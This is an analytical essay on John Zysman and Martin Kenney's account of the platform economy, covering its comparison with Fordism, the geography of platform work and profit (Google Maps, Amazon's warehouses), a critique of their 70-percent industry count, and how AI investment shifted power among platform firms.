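# John Zysman and Martin Kenney on platform power and the restructuring of capitalist accumulation

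## The argument: platforms as organizers of a new phase of capitalism

The platform economy is economic and social activity conducted through digital platforms, which are websites, apps and other online infrastructure that users rely on to exchange goods, services, information or opinions. John Zysman, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Martin Kenney, who studies technology and regional development at the University of California, Davis, introduced the term in a 2015 working paper. Both have led the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, the research group that published the paper.

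Zysman and Kenney compare platforms to factories. The factory shaped industrial economies by determining where people worked, who directed them, and who kept the proceeds. They argue that platforms now organize the economy in a comparable way, and that a platform's owner takes a share of what other people produce with it. In *Working in the Cloud* (2015), a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, they judged that platform firms were gaining power roughly equal to that of Ford in its day. In *The Rise of the Platform Economy* (2016), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, they thought this power might exceed that of the early factory owners.

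A platform owner can collect this share by taking a cut of every transaction, which Zysman and Kenney call a "tax", or by selling advertising. Neither method requires many employees. Google took in $66 billion in 2014 with about 50,000 staff, and Uber was already a global business with about 1,500. Zysman and Kenney raised the possibility that work would become more scattered than ever while platform owners centralized the transactions and the gains.

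Platforms resemble factories in how much of the economy they organize, but they move work in the opposite direction. Merchants once sent materials to households to assemble in their cottages, and factory owners brought that work into factories so they could control it. Platform owners send the work back out, as Kenney, Zysman and Bearson (2021) point out in *Transformation or Structural Change?*, but keep control through contracts and code.

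### Platforms and the people around them

Someone who makes candles at home can sell them on Amazon's Marketplace, the part of Amazon's site open to outside sellers. The Marketplace is a platform, and the candle maker is a complementor, an outside firm or person whose product or work adds value to it. Her candles give shoppers another reason to visit. The platform's ecosystem consists of all its complementors and users, including rival candle makers and shoppers. Amazon also rents computing power to other businesses, which makes it a mega-platform, the authors' term for a firm that runs several platforms across industries. Their other mega-platforms are Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. If the candle maker opened a shop on Etsy instead, she would be dealing with a sectoral platform firm, one that mainly affects a particular segment of the market. Sectoral firms also expand into new services.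 Uber, for example, began with black limousines and now also delivers meals.

Kenney and Zysman admitted that no definition yet settled what counted as a platform. Engineers use the word for a stable base of shared techniques and interfaces on which outsiders can build what they like, as app developers do on Android. Uber hardly met that standard in 2016, because nobody could use it to set up a pizza delivery service, for example. Kenney and Zysman still counted it as a platform because its algorithms ran a market.

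The term "ecosystem" also troubled Kenney and colleagues because it suggests a web of partners, whereas they describe something closer to a telephone switchboard. A candle maker and her customer, for example, can reach each other only through Amazon, which sets the terms.

### Accumulation and the Fordist comparison

Capitalist accumulation is the process by which firms make a profit and reinvest it to make more. This is harder for a whole economy than for a single firm, because the goods that new investment produces must find buyers. The French regulation school, a group of economists that formed in the 1970s around Michel Aglietta, Robert Boyer and others, asked why capitalism manages this for decades at a time and then breaks down. Their answer was the "regime of accumulation", a lasting fit between how firms produce, how income divides into wages and profits, and what households buy.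 Institutions such as wage bargaining, credit and the welfare state maintain this fit. The French word *régulation* covers all the ways they do so, not only government rules.

Fordism is their standard case. Suppose an assembly line doubles the number of cars each worker makes, but wages stay the same. The workers cannot buy the extra cars, so the owner has little reason to build another plant. If wages rise roughly in step with output, mass production creates its own mass market, and the sales pay for the next plant. In the rich countries after the Second World War, unions, consumer credit and public spending kept wages and output roughly in step, until productivity growth and profits weakened around 1970.

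Kenney and Zysman drew on this school. They saw the platform as central to a restructuring that would redirect data and, with it, money and power. Kenney and colleagues called the platform economy a new stage in capitalism's development, "perhaps, as important as the rise of Fordism", though they limited the comparison to the leading edge of the economy. In *The Platform Economy and Geography*, Kenney and Zysman (2019) extended the claim to the location of economic activity, suggesting that a new "spatial fix" was emerging. This is the geographer David Harvey's term for the way capitalism eases its crises by moving or rebuilding activity in space.

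Others have used the regulation school in a similar way. *Techno-feudalism or Platform Capitalism* (2024) opposes Yanis Varoufakis's claim that "technofeudalism" has replaced capitalism, and instead describes a change of regime within capitalism.

### Why "platform economy"

In 2015, enthusiasts called the economy forming around digital platforms the sharing economy, while critics called it the gig economy or the 1099 economy, after the American tax form for contractors. Kenney and Zysman wanted a more neutral name because they believed the label would influence how people studied and regulated platforms.

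Kenney and Zysman could also have used the term "platform capitalism". The critic Evgeny Morozov used it in the Observer in June 2015, and Nick Srnicek was at work, unknown to them, on the book that made it familiar. Kenney and colleagues later explained the choice partly by their belief that "sharing" sites and gig firms were rather small and mattered less than the way platforms were coming to organize enormous stretches of economic activity. This explains why they avoided "sharing" and "gig" better than it explains why they avoided "capitalism", since Srnicek's book also gives leading parts to Google, Facebook and Amazon, and by 2019 Kenney and Zysman had put "capitalist accumulation" into a title of their own. They differ from Srnicek mostly in emphasis. He presents the platform as a new business model within capitalism that firms took up as older sources of profit declined, while Kenney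 and Zysman begin with the technology and insist that policy and corporate strategy will determine what comes of it.

Zysman and Kenney were blunter about "sharing" platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, which make money from people's effort and possessions and gained part of their advantage by escaping rules that bound their competitors. Uber cars and Airbnb rooms do not face the inspections that taxis and hotels do. Kenney and colleagues observe that this saves a good deal of money without improving efficiency.

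Still, some serious scholars shared the hope behind the word. Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, argued in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) that people cooperating online, with no employer and often no payment, could produce things of great value, as they had with Linux and Wikipedia. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, expected in *The Sharing Economy* (2016) that crowds of individuals would supply through platforms much of the labor and capital that corporations used to assemble. In both accounts, economic power becomes less concentrated. Kenney and Zysman accepted a fair amount of this. They wrote that many people would gain flexible hours and extra income, and that cheap rented computing made it easier to start a business. The sociologist Gernot Grabher, who is skeptical of platforms, cites an average income of $924 a month for Airbnb's roughly 2.9 million hosts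 in 2020.

Averages are misleading here, though, because among people who make apps, videos and self-published books, the 2016 essay describes a few big winners and a great many who earn nothing. One of its first critics, a vice president of the Center for Global Enterprise writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Assessing the Platform Economy*, complained that Kenney and Zysman had focused too much on labor and neglected the innovation that outside developers bring to a platform. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the thesis, because many people can help make something while a few collect most of the return. Who collects it depends on who owns the platform. Uber belonged to its founders and their investors, whereas Wikipedia's contributors run it by agreed rules. Kenney and Zysman also mention a Danish farm cooperative whose members own their platform.

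### Is data like land?

In 2020 and 2021 the journal Sociologica published a debate about how deeply platforms had changed capitalism. It centered on Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of how England became a market society. Polanyi defined a commodity as something people produce for sale. He called labor, land and money "fictitious commodities" because industrial society traded them even though they did not meet this definition. Labor is human activity, land is nature, and money is a token of purchasing power. He also described a "double movement", in which the spread of markets provokes a demand for protection from them.

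Grabher and König (2020), in *Disruption, Embedded. A Polanyian Framing of the Platform Economy*, proposed data as another fictitious commodity, something sold although it was not produced for sale. Owners of costly machinery could not let it stand idle, so they needed a steady supply of labor to buy. The algorithms that match buyers with sellers need an equally steady supply of data. People generate this data while doing other things, such as getting directions from Google Maps or pressing "like" on Facebook to show approval, and firms bring it to market.

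Kenney and colleagues doubted that calling data a "fictitious commodity" added much. They compared data to the grape skins and seeds left over from winemaking, which had no value until someone found that they could be made into grappa. Those leftovers then became a real commodity. Moreover, platform firms collect and organize data to make money from it, whatever users intend. They also could find no social class tied to data in the way that landlords were tied to land, workers to labor and capitalists to money. They found only an assortment of firms selling credit scores, share prices and sports statistics.

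The grappa example is weaker than it seems, because grape skins are left over from making something for sale, while search histories and "likes" come out of daily life, which is what bothered Polanyi about the sale of labor. The missing class is a better objection, but platform firms may fill that role as the landlords of data if Sadowski is right in *The Internet of Landlords* to treat platforms as a dominant form of rentier, an owner who lives by charging others for access.

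Kenney and his co-authors came close to saying so themselves. They noted that Polanyi's transformation also produced the modern state, which gathered more data than anyone else of its time through censuses and tax records. Platform firms now hold far more data than governments do, and they act as private regulators in the spheres they control. The three conceded that this might justify the label, and with it the idea of another great transformation, but in their conclusion they left the question to the future.

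Grabher (2021), in *Enclosure 4.0*, gave up his simple formula for a different reason. Polanyi had warned that an unrestrained market would destroy people and soil, but data remains intact after a firm uses it, and copying it costs almost nothing. Grabher now preferred to call data an asset. A commodity is worth its current sale price, whereas an asset is worth the income its owner expects from it over the years, with later income discounted. A data broker such as Acxiom keeps its records of people's purchases and repeatedly sells new products based on them. The term "asset" describes this business better than "fictitious commodity" does. It also suits Kenney and Zysman's argument, because the owner keeps the data and continues to profit from it.

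The double movement was hard to find. Kenney and colleagues saw its beginnings in the disputes over whether Uber's drivers were employees. But in November 2020, 58 percent of California's voters backed Proposition 22, which let Uber, Lyft and DoorDash keep treating drivers as contractors. The companies had put $200 million into the campaign. Grabher interpreted the vote as society choosing the market over protection.

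### Accumulation or market power?

The most skeptical contribution was *The Platform Conjuncture*, by the geographers Peck and Phillips (2021). They turned from Polanyi to the historian Fernand Braudel, who divided the economy into three layers. The bottom layer is everyday material life. The middle layer is the market, where small traders compete for small profits. The top layer is the "antimarket", where a few great merchants and financiers escape competition and take the large profits. Braudel used the word "capitalism" only for this top layer. Peck and Phillips place the platform giants there and call the platform "a new machine with an old purpose". They stress that its rise owed much to permissive American antitrust law and venture capital, not just to technology. Venture capitalists put nearly $60 billion into American firms in 2015 and were willing to fund years of losses in pursuit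 of dominance.

They offer this as a supplement to work like Kenney and Zysman's, and they deny that Amazon is a modern version of a Dutch trading house. But it still challenges the claim that capitalism has entered a new phase. If monopoly has been central to capitalism for centuries, the dominance of a few firms cannot by itself show that a new phase has begun.

It also raises the question of what "accumulation" explains that "market power" does not. Market power, a firm's ability to get better prices or terms than competition would allow, accounts for much of what Kenney and Zysman describe. In the 2016 essay, they argue that many platform markets end with one or two surviving firms, that a survivor can then squeeze drivers, sellers and customers, and that a rival such as Lyft might limit this. An antitrust economist could make the same argument without drawing on the regulation school.

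Accumulation covers some things that market power leaves out. One is the creation of new markets. A monopolist's power determines how the gains in a market are divided, but renting out spare rooms and selling advertising around people's friendships brought into commerce things that had mostly stayed outside it, and might have done so even under strong competition. Another is how profits are used. The critic from the Center for Global Enterprise pointed out in 2016 that American platform companies were investing a good portion of theirs in artificial intelligence and automation. Amazon has also used each of its businesses to enter the next.

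The regulation school, however, asked who buys the output, and Kenney and Zysman say little about this. Fordism counted as a regime because rising wages created the customers. In 2016 they asked whether the platform world had a Henry Ford, someone who saw that everyone in his ecosystem needs a decent income to buy his products. They did not find one, and in their 2021 paper they identify no wage bargain or other source of demand that would support platforms as rising wages supported the car plants. Their comparison with Fordism is persuasive about the reach of the leading firms, but it does not yet show that platforms have given capitalism a new way of sustaining itself.

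## Where work and profit go: West Coast headquarters, Google Maps and Amazon's warehouses

Fordism shaped economic geography as well as the wage bargain. *Geographic Implications of Platforms for Labor* (2021), a working paper from Zysman and Kenney's research group, notes that mass production built up the industrial Midwest and influenced the design of American cities. In *The platform economy*, Kenney and Zysman (2020) argue that platforms also shape geography, spreading economic activity to wherever people have a phone while control and profit collect in a few places, chiefly the West Coast of the United States.

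In the abstract, they complain that economic geographers have underrated this. According to the 2021 working paper, geographers studied the internet during the boom of the 1990s, mostly concluded that it would reinforce existing business structures, and lost interest after the crash. Zysman and Kenney have stated the claim more strongly over time. *Spatial implications of the platform economy*, a 2023 handbook chapter by Kenney, Zysman and colleagues, calls platforms "gigantic machines for organizationally and spatially centralizing value".

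### Headquarters

Of the five mega-platforms, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Google have their headquarters in Silicon Valley, and Amazon and Microsoft have theirs in and around Seattle. *What Polanyi Teaches Us about the Platform Economy and Structural Change* (Kenney, Zysman and Bearson, 2020) adds China as another center. Its major platforms had more than 750 million users but did most of their business in China. Smaller platform firms are more scattered, with Etsy in Brooklyn, Spotify in Stockholm and Booking.com in Amsterdam.

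Kenney and Zysman's claim concerns where salaries, decisions and gains from rising share prices end up, which Google's or Amazon's market share doesn't measure. A firm can be huge without concentrating much in one place. A carmaker that wants to sell more cars has to build plants and pay wages in the towns where they stand. A platform firm can enter a town as soon as people there download its app, and Davies, Donald and Gray (2023) note in *The power of platforms* that such firms can disrupt a place while investing very little in it. The town's drivers and shopkeepers then add to the revenue of a company that may employ nobody there.

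The location of a company's headquarters, however, only roughly indicates where the gains go. Dividends go to shareholders all over the world, and Apple long booked much of its foreign profit in Ireland. The gains most likely to stay near headquarters are those of founders and office staff, who own stock and tend to live nearby.

### The spatial fix

Kenney and Zysman mentioned an emerging "new spatial fix" in the abstract of their December 2019 draft, but not in the abstract of the published paper.

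In *Globalization and the “Spatial Fix”* (2001), Harvey plays on three senses of "fix", which can mean fastening something in place, repairing a problem, or giving an addict relief that lasts only until the craving returns. The problem to be repaired is overaccumulation, in which capital and workers both sit idle because nobody can find a profitable way to combine them. Investors can relieve it by going elsewhere. In the crisis years of the nineteenth century, British capital and labor crossed the Atlantic to start up production in North America. After 1945, suburban building absorbed surplus capital and labor within the United States. But suburbs need highways, which tie up a great deal of money in things that cannot move. This landscape can later get in the way of the next profitable arrangement, and its owners then have to write it off.

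By this definition, a cluster of headquarters is not a spatial fix, because it provides no outlet for surplus capital. Warehouses and data centers are better candidates. Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested more than $200 billion in data centers in 2024, and half-empty shopping malls closely resemble the devalued landscape Harvey describes. A fix also needs a crisis to relieve, and Kenney and Zysman don't identify one in either abstract. In Srnicek's account, firms turned to platforms as older sources of profit declined, and that decline could be the crisis. Even then, a new fix would not prove that capitalism had entered a new phase, because Harvey thinks it has moved from one spatial fix to the next since at least 1492.

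### Who works where

Most research on platform work deals with drivers, couriers and online freelancers, but Kenney and Zysman include anyone whose activity creates value for a platform, paid or not. Their 2020 paper uses a taxonomy of this work that is detailed in companion papers. Kenney, Rouvinen and Zysman (2019), in *Employment, Work, and Value Creation in the Era of Digital Platforms*, distinguish work for the platform firm, work that a platform mediates, and content creation. Bearson, Kenney and Zysman (2019), in *New Work and Value Creation in the Platform Economy*, add people who raise money through crowdfunding. Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2023), in *Understanding work in the online platform economy*, separate warehouse workers from office staff, which matters a good deal at Amazon. The table combines the main groups from these versions.

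| Group | Where they work | How they are paid |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff of the platform firm | Company campuses | Salary, stock and perks |
| Warehouse workers | Fulfillment centers | Hourly wages |
| Contractors | Alongside the staff, or remotely | Salary, hourly or by the job, usually with fewer benefits |
| Sellers on Amazon or Etsy | Their own premises, often at home | The margin on each sale, less fees |
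| Drivers and couriers | Near the customer | By the job, usually at a price the platform sets |
| Online freelancers | Anywhere with a connection | By the project |
| Makers of videos, apps and books | Anywhere with a connection | A share of sales or advertising; most earn little |
| Web staff at other firms | Wherever their employer has them | Salary from that employer |
| Users | Wherever they use the service | Free use of the service |

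Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, shows the gap between a platform's employees and the people who sell through it. In 2018 it had 874 employees, and many of its advertised jobs paid more than $100,000. It also had 1.9 million sellers, 97 percent of whom worked from home. Bearson and colleagues calculated that a seller kept about $18 on an average item after fees and would have to sell 227 items a month to match the median pay of American craft workers and artists. The calculation leaves out the cost of materials such as yarn or clay, so the number of sales needed is higher. Freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, did business in more than 180 countries and averaged about $4,160 each in the year to June 2018.

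The table includes web staff at other firms because their work also benefits platforms. Nike, for example, pays people to build its website as a cost of doing business. Google indexes the site and can sell an advertisement to Nike or a competitor when someone searches for Nike, so Google in effect gets their labor for free. Kenney and colleagues believe that this group of web staff is far larger than the platforms' own workforce.

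Such a broad definition makes the totals hard to interpret. Bearson and colleagues estimate that more than 35 million people contribute value to Etsy, but 33.4 million of them are its customers. Although shoppers' clicks give Etsy useful data, readers can learn little about who does the work from a total that counts a shopper and an engineer equally. The taxonomy is more useful for tracing where people work and what they get for it.

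### Google Maps

When a café owner fills in a free business profile, Google can show the café to people nearby who search for coffee. Customers leave reviews and photographs, and their phones may record when they visited. This information makes the map more useful and attracts more users, until the café can hardly do without a listing. Google can then sell the café, or a nearby competitor, a more prominent position. Kenney and colleagues call what Google controls here "discoverability" and argue that it lets Google tax transactions as local as a restaurant meal. Google can be involved even when the customer searches elsewhere, because the review site Yelp shows its restaurants on a Google map.

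Google pays for only part of the work behind Google Maps. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2012 press report that 7,100 people worked on it, 6,000 of them contractors. Business owners and users supply much of the local information without pay. Near Media's *Why Google’s typical local search results do not comply with DMA* describes a box of local businesses that takes the first or second unpaid position in most searches Google considers local. Almost everything in the box comes from business profiles and Maps users. Near Media is not a neutral source, since it is arguing that Google breaks European law, but anyone can check the box's position.

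The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms favor their own services. After it took effect, Google stopped steering European searchers to its own maps as it had before. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* compares EU countries with others before and after the change. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21 percent in the EU, overall visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and neither Bing Maps nor any other competitor gained. People apparently took an extra step to reach Google Maps, perhaps from habit or because they thought it was better, so the old shortcut was not the only reason they used it.

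The café is still on its side street, but some of its advertising money, which might once have gone to a local newspaper, now goes to Google. "Tax" is a fair word for this if the café has to advertise to be seen. A café that gets enough customers from its free listing pays nothing, and its poor location probably hurts it less than before. Google Maps can therefore bring customers to out-of-the-way places while its advertising income goes to a firm in California, as we would expect if Kenney and Zysman are right. The case explains well how this happens but is less useful for judging how much money has moved.

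Odendaal (2025) argues in *Infrastructuration and spatial governance* that when urban services come to rely on Google, its norms and procedures can become part of how a city runs and may then be very hard to change.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon moves goods as well as information, so its effect on location is easier to see. A shopper who used to drive to a store now orders from home, and the goods come from a warehouse. Kenney and colleagues write that these warehouses are in nondescript industrial parks on the outskirts of cities. The 2021 working paper describes the effect on shopping centers and main streets as a "hollowing-out", which the pandemic reinforced.

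Jobs have moved too, though not only because of Amazon. Bearson and colleagues cite an estimate that warehousing and online retail added 405,000 American jobs between 2007 and 2017, while hours worked in physical stores fell by the equivalent of 140,000 full-time jobs. They report that retail's share of employment had stayed fairly steady since 1954. Growth at warehouse clubs and supercenters did more than e-commerce to offset the decline of department stores.

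*E-commerce and logistics sprawl* (Fried and Goodchild, 2023) is the best check on Zysman and Kenney's picture of the outskirts. Fried and Goodchild analyzed 910 Amazon sites that opened in 89 US metropolitan areas between 2013 and 2021. They measured each site's distance to the center of the area's population in the year it opened. Because many American cities have more than one center, they also used a measure that accounts for where people live across the whole area.

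Amazon's network has three levels. Fulfillment centers and import terminals hold the stock, sortation centers and air hubs divide parcels by destination, and delivery stations load the vans that go to people's homes. Fried and Goodchild found that some of the sites handling the last leg of delivery were closer to consumers than the warehouses that supplied them. The pattern varied by facility type, market size and opening year.

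Amazon's fulfillment centers and delivery stations serve different purposes, so they suit different locations. A fulfillment center covers about a million square feet, and according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *E-Commerce Facilities Operated by Amazon in the United States, 2021*, cheap land and low taxes strongly influence where Amazon puts one. A delivery station is much smaller, and a central site can be worth a higher rent because it shortens the day's driving. LVMT's *Brief Amazon report* (2022), from a French transport research laboratory, likewise describes very large warehouses on the periphery and small or medium-sized sites in urban areas. Kenney and Zysman's account of warehouses on the outskirts fits the fulfillment centers but leaves out the buildings that Amazon has been placing closer to its customers.

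Fried and Goodchild review earlier work showing that warehouses were leaving some city centers before Amazon's delivery network existed. Between 1998 and 2009, warehouses spread outward in Los Angeles but not in Seattle, Amazon's home city. Researchers attribute these differences to factors such as zoning, land prices and access to highways. Fried and Goodchild did not examine whether Amazon's own sites moved outward over time or what happened to nearby shops.

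This may not all be due to platforms. Garcia Calvo and colleagues state that when Amazon sells its own stock from its own warehouse, the sale is e-commerce but does not go through a platform. An online store with no outside sellers would still need big warehouses on cheap land. The case is therefore stronger evidence that online shopping relocates retail work than that platforms do. The Marketplace adds income from other people's sales, since Amazon also stores and ships goods for outside sellers.

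Pay differences fit the central claim more closely. Amazon has warehouses in dozens of metropolitan areas, while its top managers work in Seattle. In 2019, Bearson and colleagues reported salaries of $54,000 to $160,000 for direct employees in Amazon's self-publishing business. Amazon's minimum wage was $15 an hour, or about $31,000 a year for full-time work.

### The platform fix

In *The Platform Fix*, Repenning and Hardaker (2024) draw on 57 interviews, 200 questionnaires and long-term observation online and offline to argue that platforms ease some economic problems of cities by connecting people across distance. A platform can therefore look like the solution to a shopkeeper whose street is losing customers. But the underlying problem often remains, and platforms become infrastructure that is difficult to do without as more people rely on them.

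If the shopkeeper starts selling through Instagram, she may find enough customers to stay in business, but the street outside keeps emptying, and her income now depends on how Instagram ranks her posts. This resembles Harvey's comparison with the addict. It also improves on Kenney and Zysman's account by explaining that people accept the arrangement because they get something they need, at least for a while.

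The change shifts the meaning of the term. Harvey's fix deals with surplus capital, whereas Repenning and Hardaker write about problems that shopkeepers and cities want solved. A platform can do both, as when investors fund a delivery service that rescues restaurants, but it can also help a shopkeeper without absorbing any surplus capital. *Digital fix under state entrepreneurialism* (2026) applies the term more broadly still, to the "smart city" program in Hangzhou, China. If every digital change to a city counts as a fix, the term no longer explains much about accumulation.

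### Did AI strengthen the leading platforms?

Kenney and Zysman expected artificial intelligence to strengthen the platform leaders. In the 2019 draft's abstract, they pointed to the leaders' data, research teams and capital. In the published abstract, they added computing power.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the three, only Google was a mega-platform in 2020. OpenAI was then a fairly small research company, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

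Two of the giants' expected advantages were easier to overcome than the forecast implied. The giants had unmatched records of what people clicked on and bought, but newcomers could train language models largely on public text. The giants also employed many of the best researchers, but those researchers could leave.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate the world market for cloud computing, as World Commerce Review's *Big techs’ AI empire* describes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous amounts of computing power. The consultancy HFS Research points out that Microsoft funds OpenAI and then bills it for computing, while Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and compete for its business. Some of the money invested in OpenAI and Anthropic thus returns to the investors as revenue.

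Capital mattered too. The giants bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and signed cloud contracts with them, whereas Kenney and Zysman, in the published abstract, expected them to spend their capital on acquisitions. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024 and became its main partner for training models, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*. In the draft, Kenney and Zysman wrote of using capital to "capture" threatening technologies, and that looser word fits these deals better. But an investor with a stake and a contract has less control than an owner. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement to make it less exclusive, according to the same timeline.

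The forecast about firms was therefore about half right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have gained a large new business from AI and a share in their challengers' success. But those challengers have built models as good as Google's or better, and Apple and Facebook have gained much less from their advantages. The chipmaker Nvidia, which was not on Kenney and Zysman's list, has also profited from AI and now ranks with the platform firms among the world's most valuable companies.

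The claim about place has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, less than an hour's drive from Google's headquarters, and Nvidia is in Silicon Valley. Kenney and Zysman's four advantages belong to firms, and the newcomers started without most of them, so those advantages cannot fully explain why the newcomers are there. A more likely reason is that researchers and investors were already in the region, so a founder could leave one company and start another without moving. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is a partial exception. It is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014, so the profits belong to a company in California.

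China is the more serious rival, as Zysman and Kenney's account of platform headquarters would suggest. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. A company in Lagos or Lyon can run one on its own machines without paying OpenAI or Anthropic for each use. If open-weight models stay this close to the best closed ones, AI could spread around the world while sending less of the profit to the West Coast than search and online shopping did.

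## How far platforms reach: 451 service industries and Amazon's expansion

To find out how much of the economy is affected by platforms, Kenney, Bearson and Zysman (2021) examined American service industries one at a time in *The Platform Economy Matures*. They concluded that platforms potentially affect 70 percent of these industries, which together have more than 5.2 million establishments. An establishment is a single physical location where a firm does business, so a chain of 40 restaurants counts as 40 establishments.

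### Counting industries

The industries come from the North American Industry Classification System, whose narrowest categories have six-digit codes, such as 722511 for full-service restaurants and 486110 for crude oil pipelines. Kenney and colleagues dropped nine service codes, including the postal service, mostly because the Census Bureau's establishment data did not cover them, which left 451. They also excluded manufacturing, because platforms had changed how goods are sold but not how they are made. Procter & Gamble, for example, designed a box of Tide that is easier for Amazon to ship, but the detergent inside is the same.

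Two trained coders then answered a fixed set of questions about each industry. They first asked whether a platform with "reasonable market presence" significantly intermediated transactions. If so, they asked where the buyer completed the purchase. A business that rents storage space through Flowspace, a site listing warehouses, pays on the site, so the coders recorded a direct effect on warehousing. A diner who finds a restaurant on Yelp usually pays at the restaurant, so they recorded an indirect effect on restaurants. The coders relied mostly on what they already knew and researched only the more obscure industries.

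| Effect | Share of industries | Establishments in them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34% | 2,037,384 | Electronics stores (Amazon) |
| Indirect | 36% | 3,234,412 | Full-service restaurants (Yelp) |
| None | 30% | 1,096,823 | Crude oil pipelines |

The affected industries contain about 83 percent of all the establishments, more than their share of the codes, because they include very common businesses such as full-service restaurants, of which there are about 250,000. Direct effects were most common in retail. Restaurants, repair shops and museums mostly showed indirect effects, while hospitals, telecommunications companies and gas stations showed none.

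Amazon directly affected 9 percent of the industries, which contain about 602,000 establishments. Yelp indirectly affected 11 percent, which contain nearly 1.8 million. Yelp is a far smaller company than Amazon, so the number of industries a platform reaches is a poor guide to its power. An indirect effect can still cost a business money. Kenney and colleagues cite a press report that Yelp was putting its own phone numbers on restaurants' pages so it could charge them referral fees of 15 to 20 percent.

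### How far the coders agreed

The two coders chose the same label for 307 of the 451 industries, or 68 percent. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. One coder chose "direct" for 175 industries and the other for 190. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "direct" about 16 percent of the time, "indirect" 7 percent and "no effect" 11 percent. Chance alone would therefore give 34 percent agreement. A statistic called kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

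kappa = (0.681 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.51

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.51 is moderate. On the simpler question of whether any platform mattered, the coders agreed 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55.

Kenney and colleagues' table also allows a rough check on the headline figure. Both coders saw a platform effect in 256 industries (57 percent), and at least one did in 347 (77 percent). The published figure of 70 percent falls between the two. The coders took the 91 disputed industries to Martin Kenney, settled most of them with him, and recorded the few they could not settle as "no effect". To reach 70 percent, they must have coded about 60 of the 91 as affected. One of the people making the argument thus helped move the figure from 57 percent toward 70. Even if all 91 had been coded as unaffected, however, platforms would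 still affect a majority of the industries.

The split between direct and indirect effects is less reliable. In 53 industries the coders agreed that a platform had an effect but disagreed about which kind, and the rules classified all of these as indirect. Both coders had independently called only 77 industries indirect, fewer than half of the roughly 160 that got that label.

### Contact with a platform is not dependence on it

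If a single platform has a reasonable presence in an industry, the total includes every establishment in that industry. All 5,513 ambulance establishments count as directly affected because of Uber. Moskatel and Slusky (2019), in *Did UberX reduce ambulance volume?*, compared cities that UberX entered at different times and found that it cut ambulance trips per head by at least 6.7 percent, which they attributed to low-risk patients taking a car instead. That leaves most of the ambulance business unchanged. Similarly, the count includes 12,317 general warehouses because of Flowspace, whose network had a little over 1,000.

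The ambulance case also fits the definition badly. A direct effect is supposed to mean that buyer and seller deal with each other on the platform, but people don't book ambulances through Uber. Uber takes some of the ambulance company's customers, as any competitor might. The company doesn't pay Uber or need its permission to operate. Yet the coders would record a direct effect for it, just as they would for a candle maker who sells through Amazon and pays what Zysman and Kenney call a tax.

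The 70 percent is best read as a measure of exposure, the share of service industries in which a business is likely to come across a platform. The share of business done through platforms is much smaller in retail and unknown for most of the other industries. The coders marked every type of food and beverage store as directly affected, for example, yet Kenney and colleagues write that Amazon has "little power" in groceries. Online grocery sales have grown a good deal since then, reaching a record $12.7 billion in December 2025, but Nosh's *Amazon Closes Fresh, Go Stores to Focus on Grocery Delivery* still describes e-commerce as a relatively small part of grocery shopping. For retail as a whole, the Census Bureau put online sales at about 16 percent of the total in 2024. That figure includes purchases from stores' own websites, which involve no platform as Kenney and colleagues define the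 term.

The coders also left out many platforms that would have raised the count. They excluded Google Search because it was "virtually everywhere", Amazon's cloud and Shopify because these work behind the scenes, and platforms founded outside the United States. The last rule seems to have been applied loosely, since the results mention Spotify and Booking.com. Excluding Google Search was sensible because almost every business wants to appear in its results, so including it would have pushed the figure toward 100 percent and made the industries impossible to tell apart. But the headline figure therefore depends heavily on which platforms the coders chose to count.

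They admit several of these problems in the appendix. The coders used their own judgment, "reasonable market presence" is subjective, and one platform's presence does not mean that an industry has been transformed. The appendix fits the evidence better than the main text, where they less carefully describe the affected industries as "being reorganized by platforms".

Kenney and colleagues also suggest a stronger test. A researcher could find out when the first platform entered each industry, then use the government's establishment data, which go back many years, to see what happened to jobs and the number of businesses. Industries with no platform would serve as a control group. The same data exist for smaller areas, so this approach could test the geographic claims too. Unlike the coders' labels, it would measure an effect, though it would have trouble separating the effect of platforms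 from everything else that changed when people moved online.

### How Amazon grew

The second half of the study describes how Amazon expanded from one industry into the next. Kenney and colleagues sort this growth into eight "vectors", or lines of expansion.

| Line of expansion | Some of the main steps |
|---|---|
| Its own product sales | Books first, CDs in 1998, more than 50 categories by 2020 |
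| Marketplace | Outside sellers made more than half of merchandise sales by 2015 |
| Logistics | Two distribution centers in 1997; 3.5 billion packages delivered in the US in 2019 |
| Cloud services | Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006; about a third of the market by late 2019 |
| Other countries | Britain and Germany in 1998, Japan and France in 2000 |
| Entertainment | A film and television studio in 2010; the gaming site Twitch in 2014 |
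| Physical stores | A Seattle bookstore in 2015; the grocer Whole Foods in 2017 |
| Devices | The Kindle e-reader in 2007, later the Alexa speakers |

The links between these lines of business matter more than the individual lines. With more orders, Amazon can afford more warehouses and put some of them nearer to its customers, which makes fast delivery cheaper to offer. In 2005 Amazon introduced Prime, which gave members free two-day shipping for $79 a year. Because members had already paid for shipping, they had a good reason to look on Amazon first, so Prime brought in more orders, which justified more warehouses.

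In 2006 Amazon began storing and shipping goods for its outside sellers. It shipped so many parcels that carriers gave it better rates than a small seller could get, so it could charge sellers less than they would pay on their own and still make a profit. Their goods also widened Amazon's selection without Amazon having to buy stock that might take a year to sell. In 2010 Amazon listed 8,010 digital camera products, while Walmart's website had 408 and a Walmart store had 30. The wider choice attracted more shoppers, and their orders started the process again.

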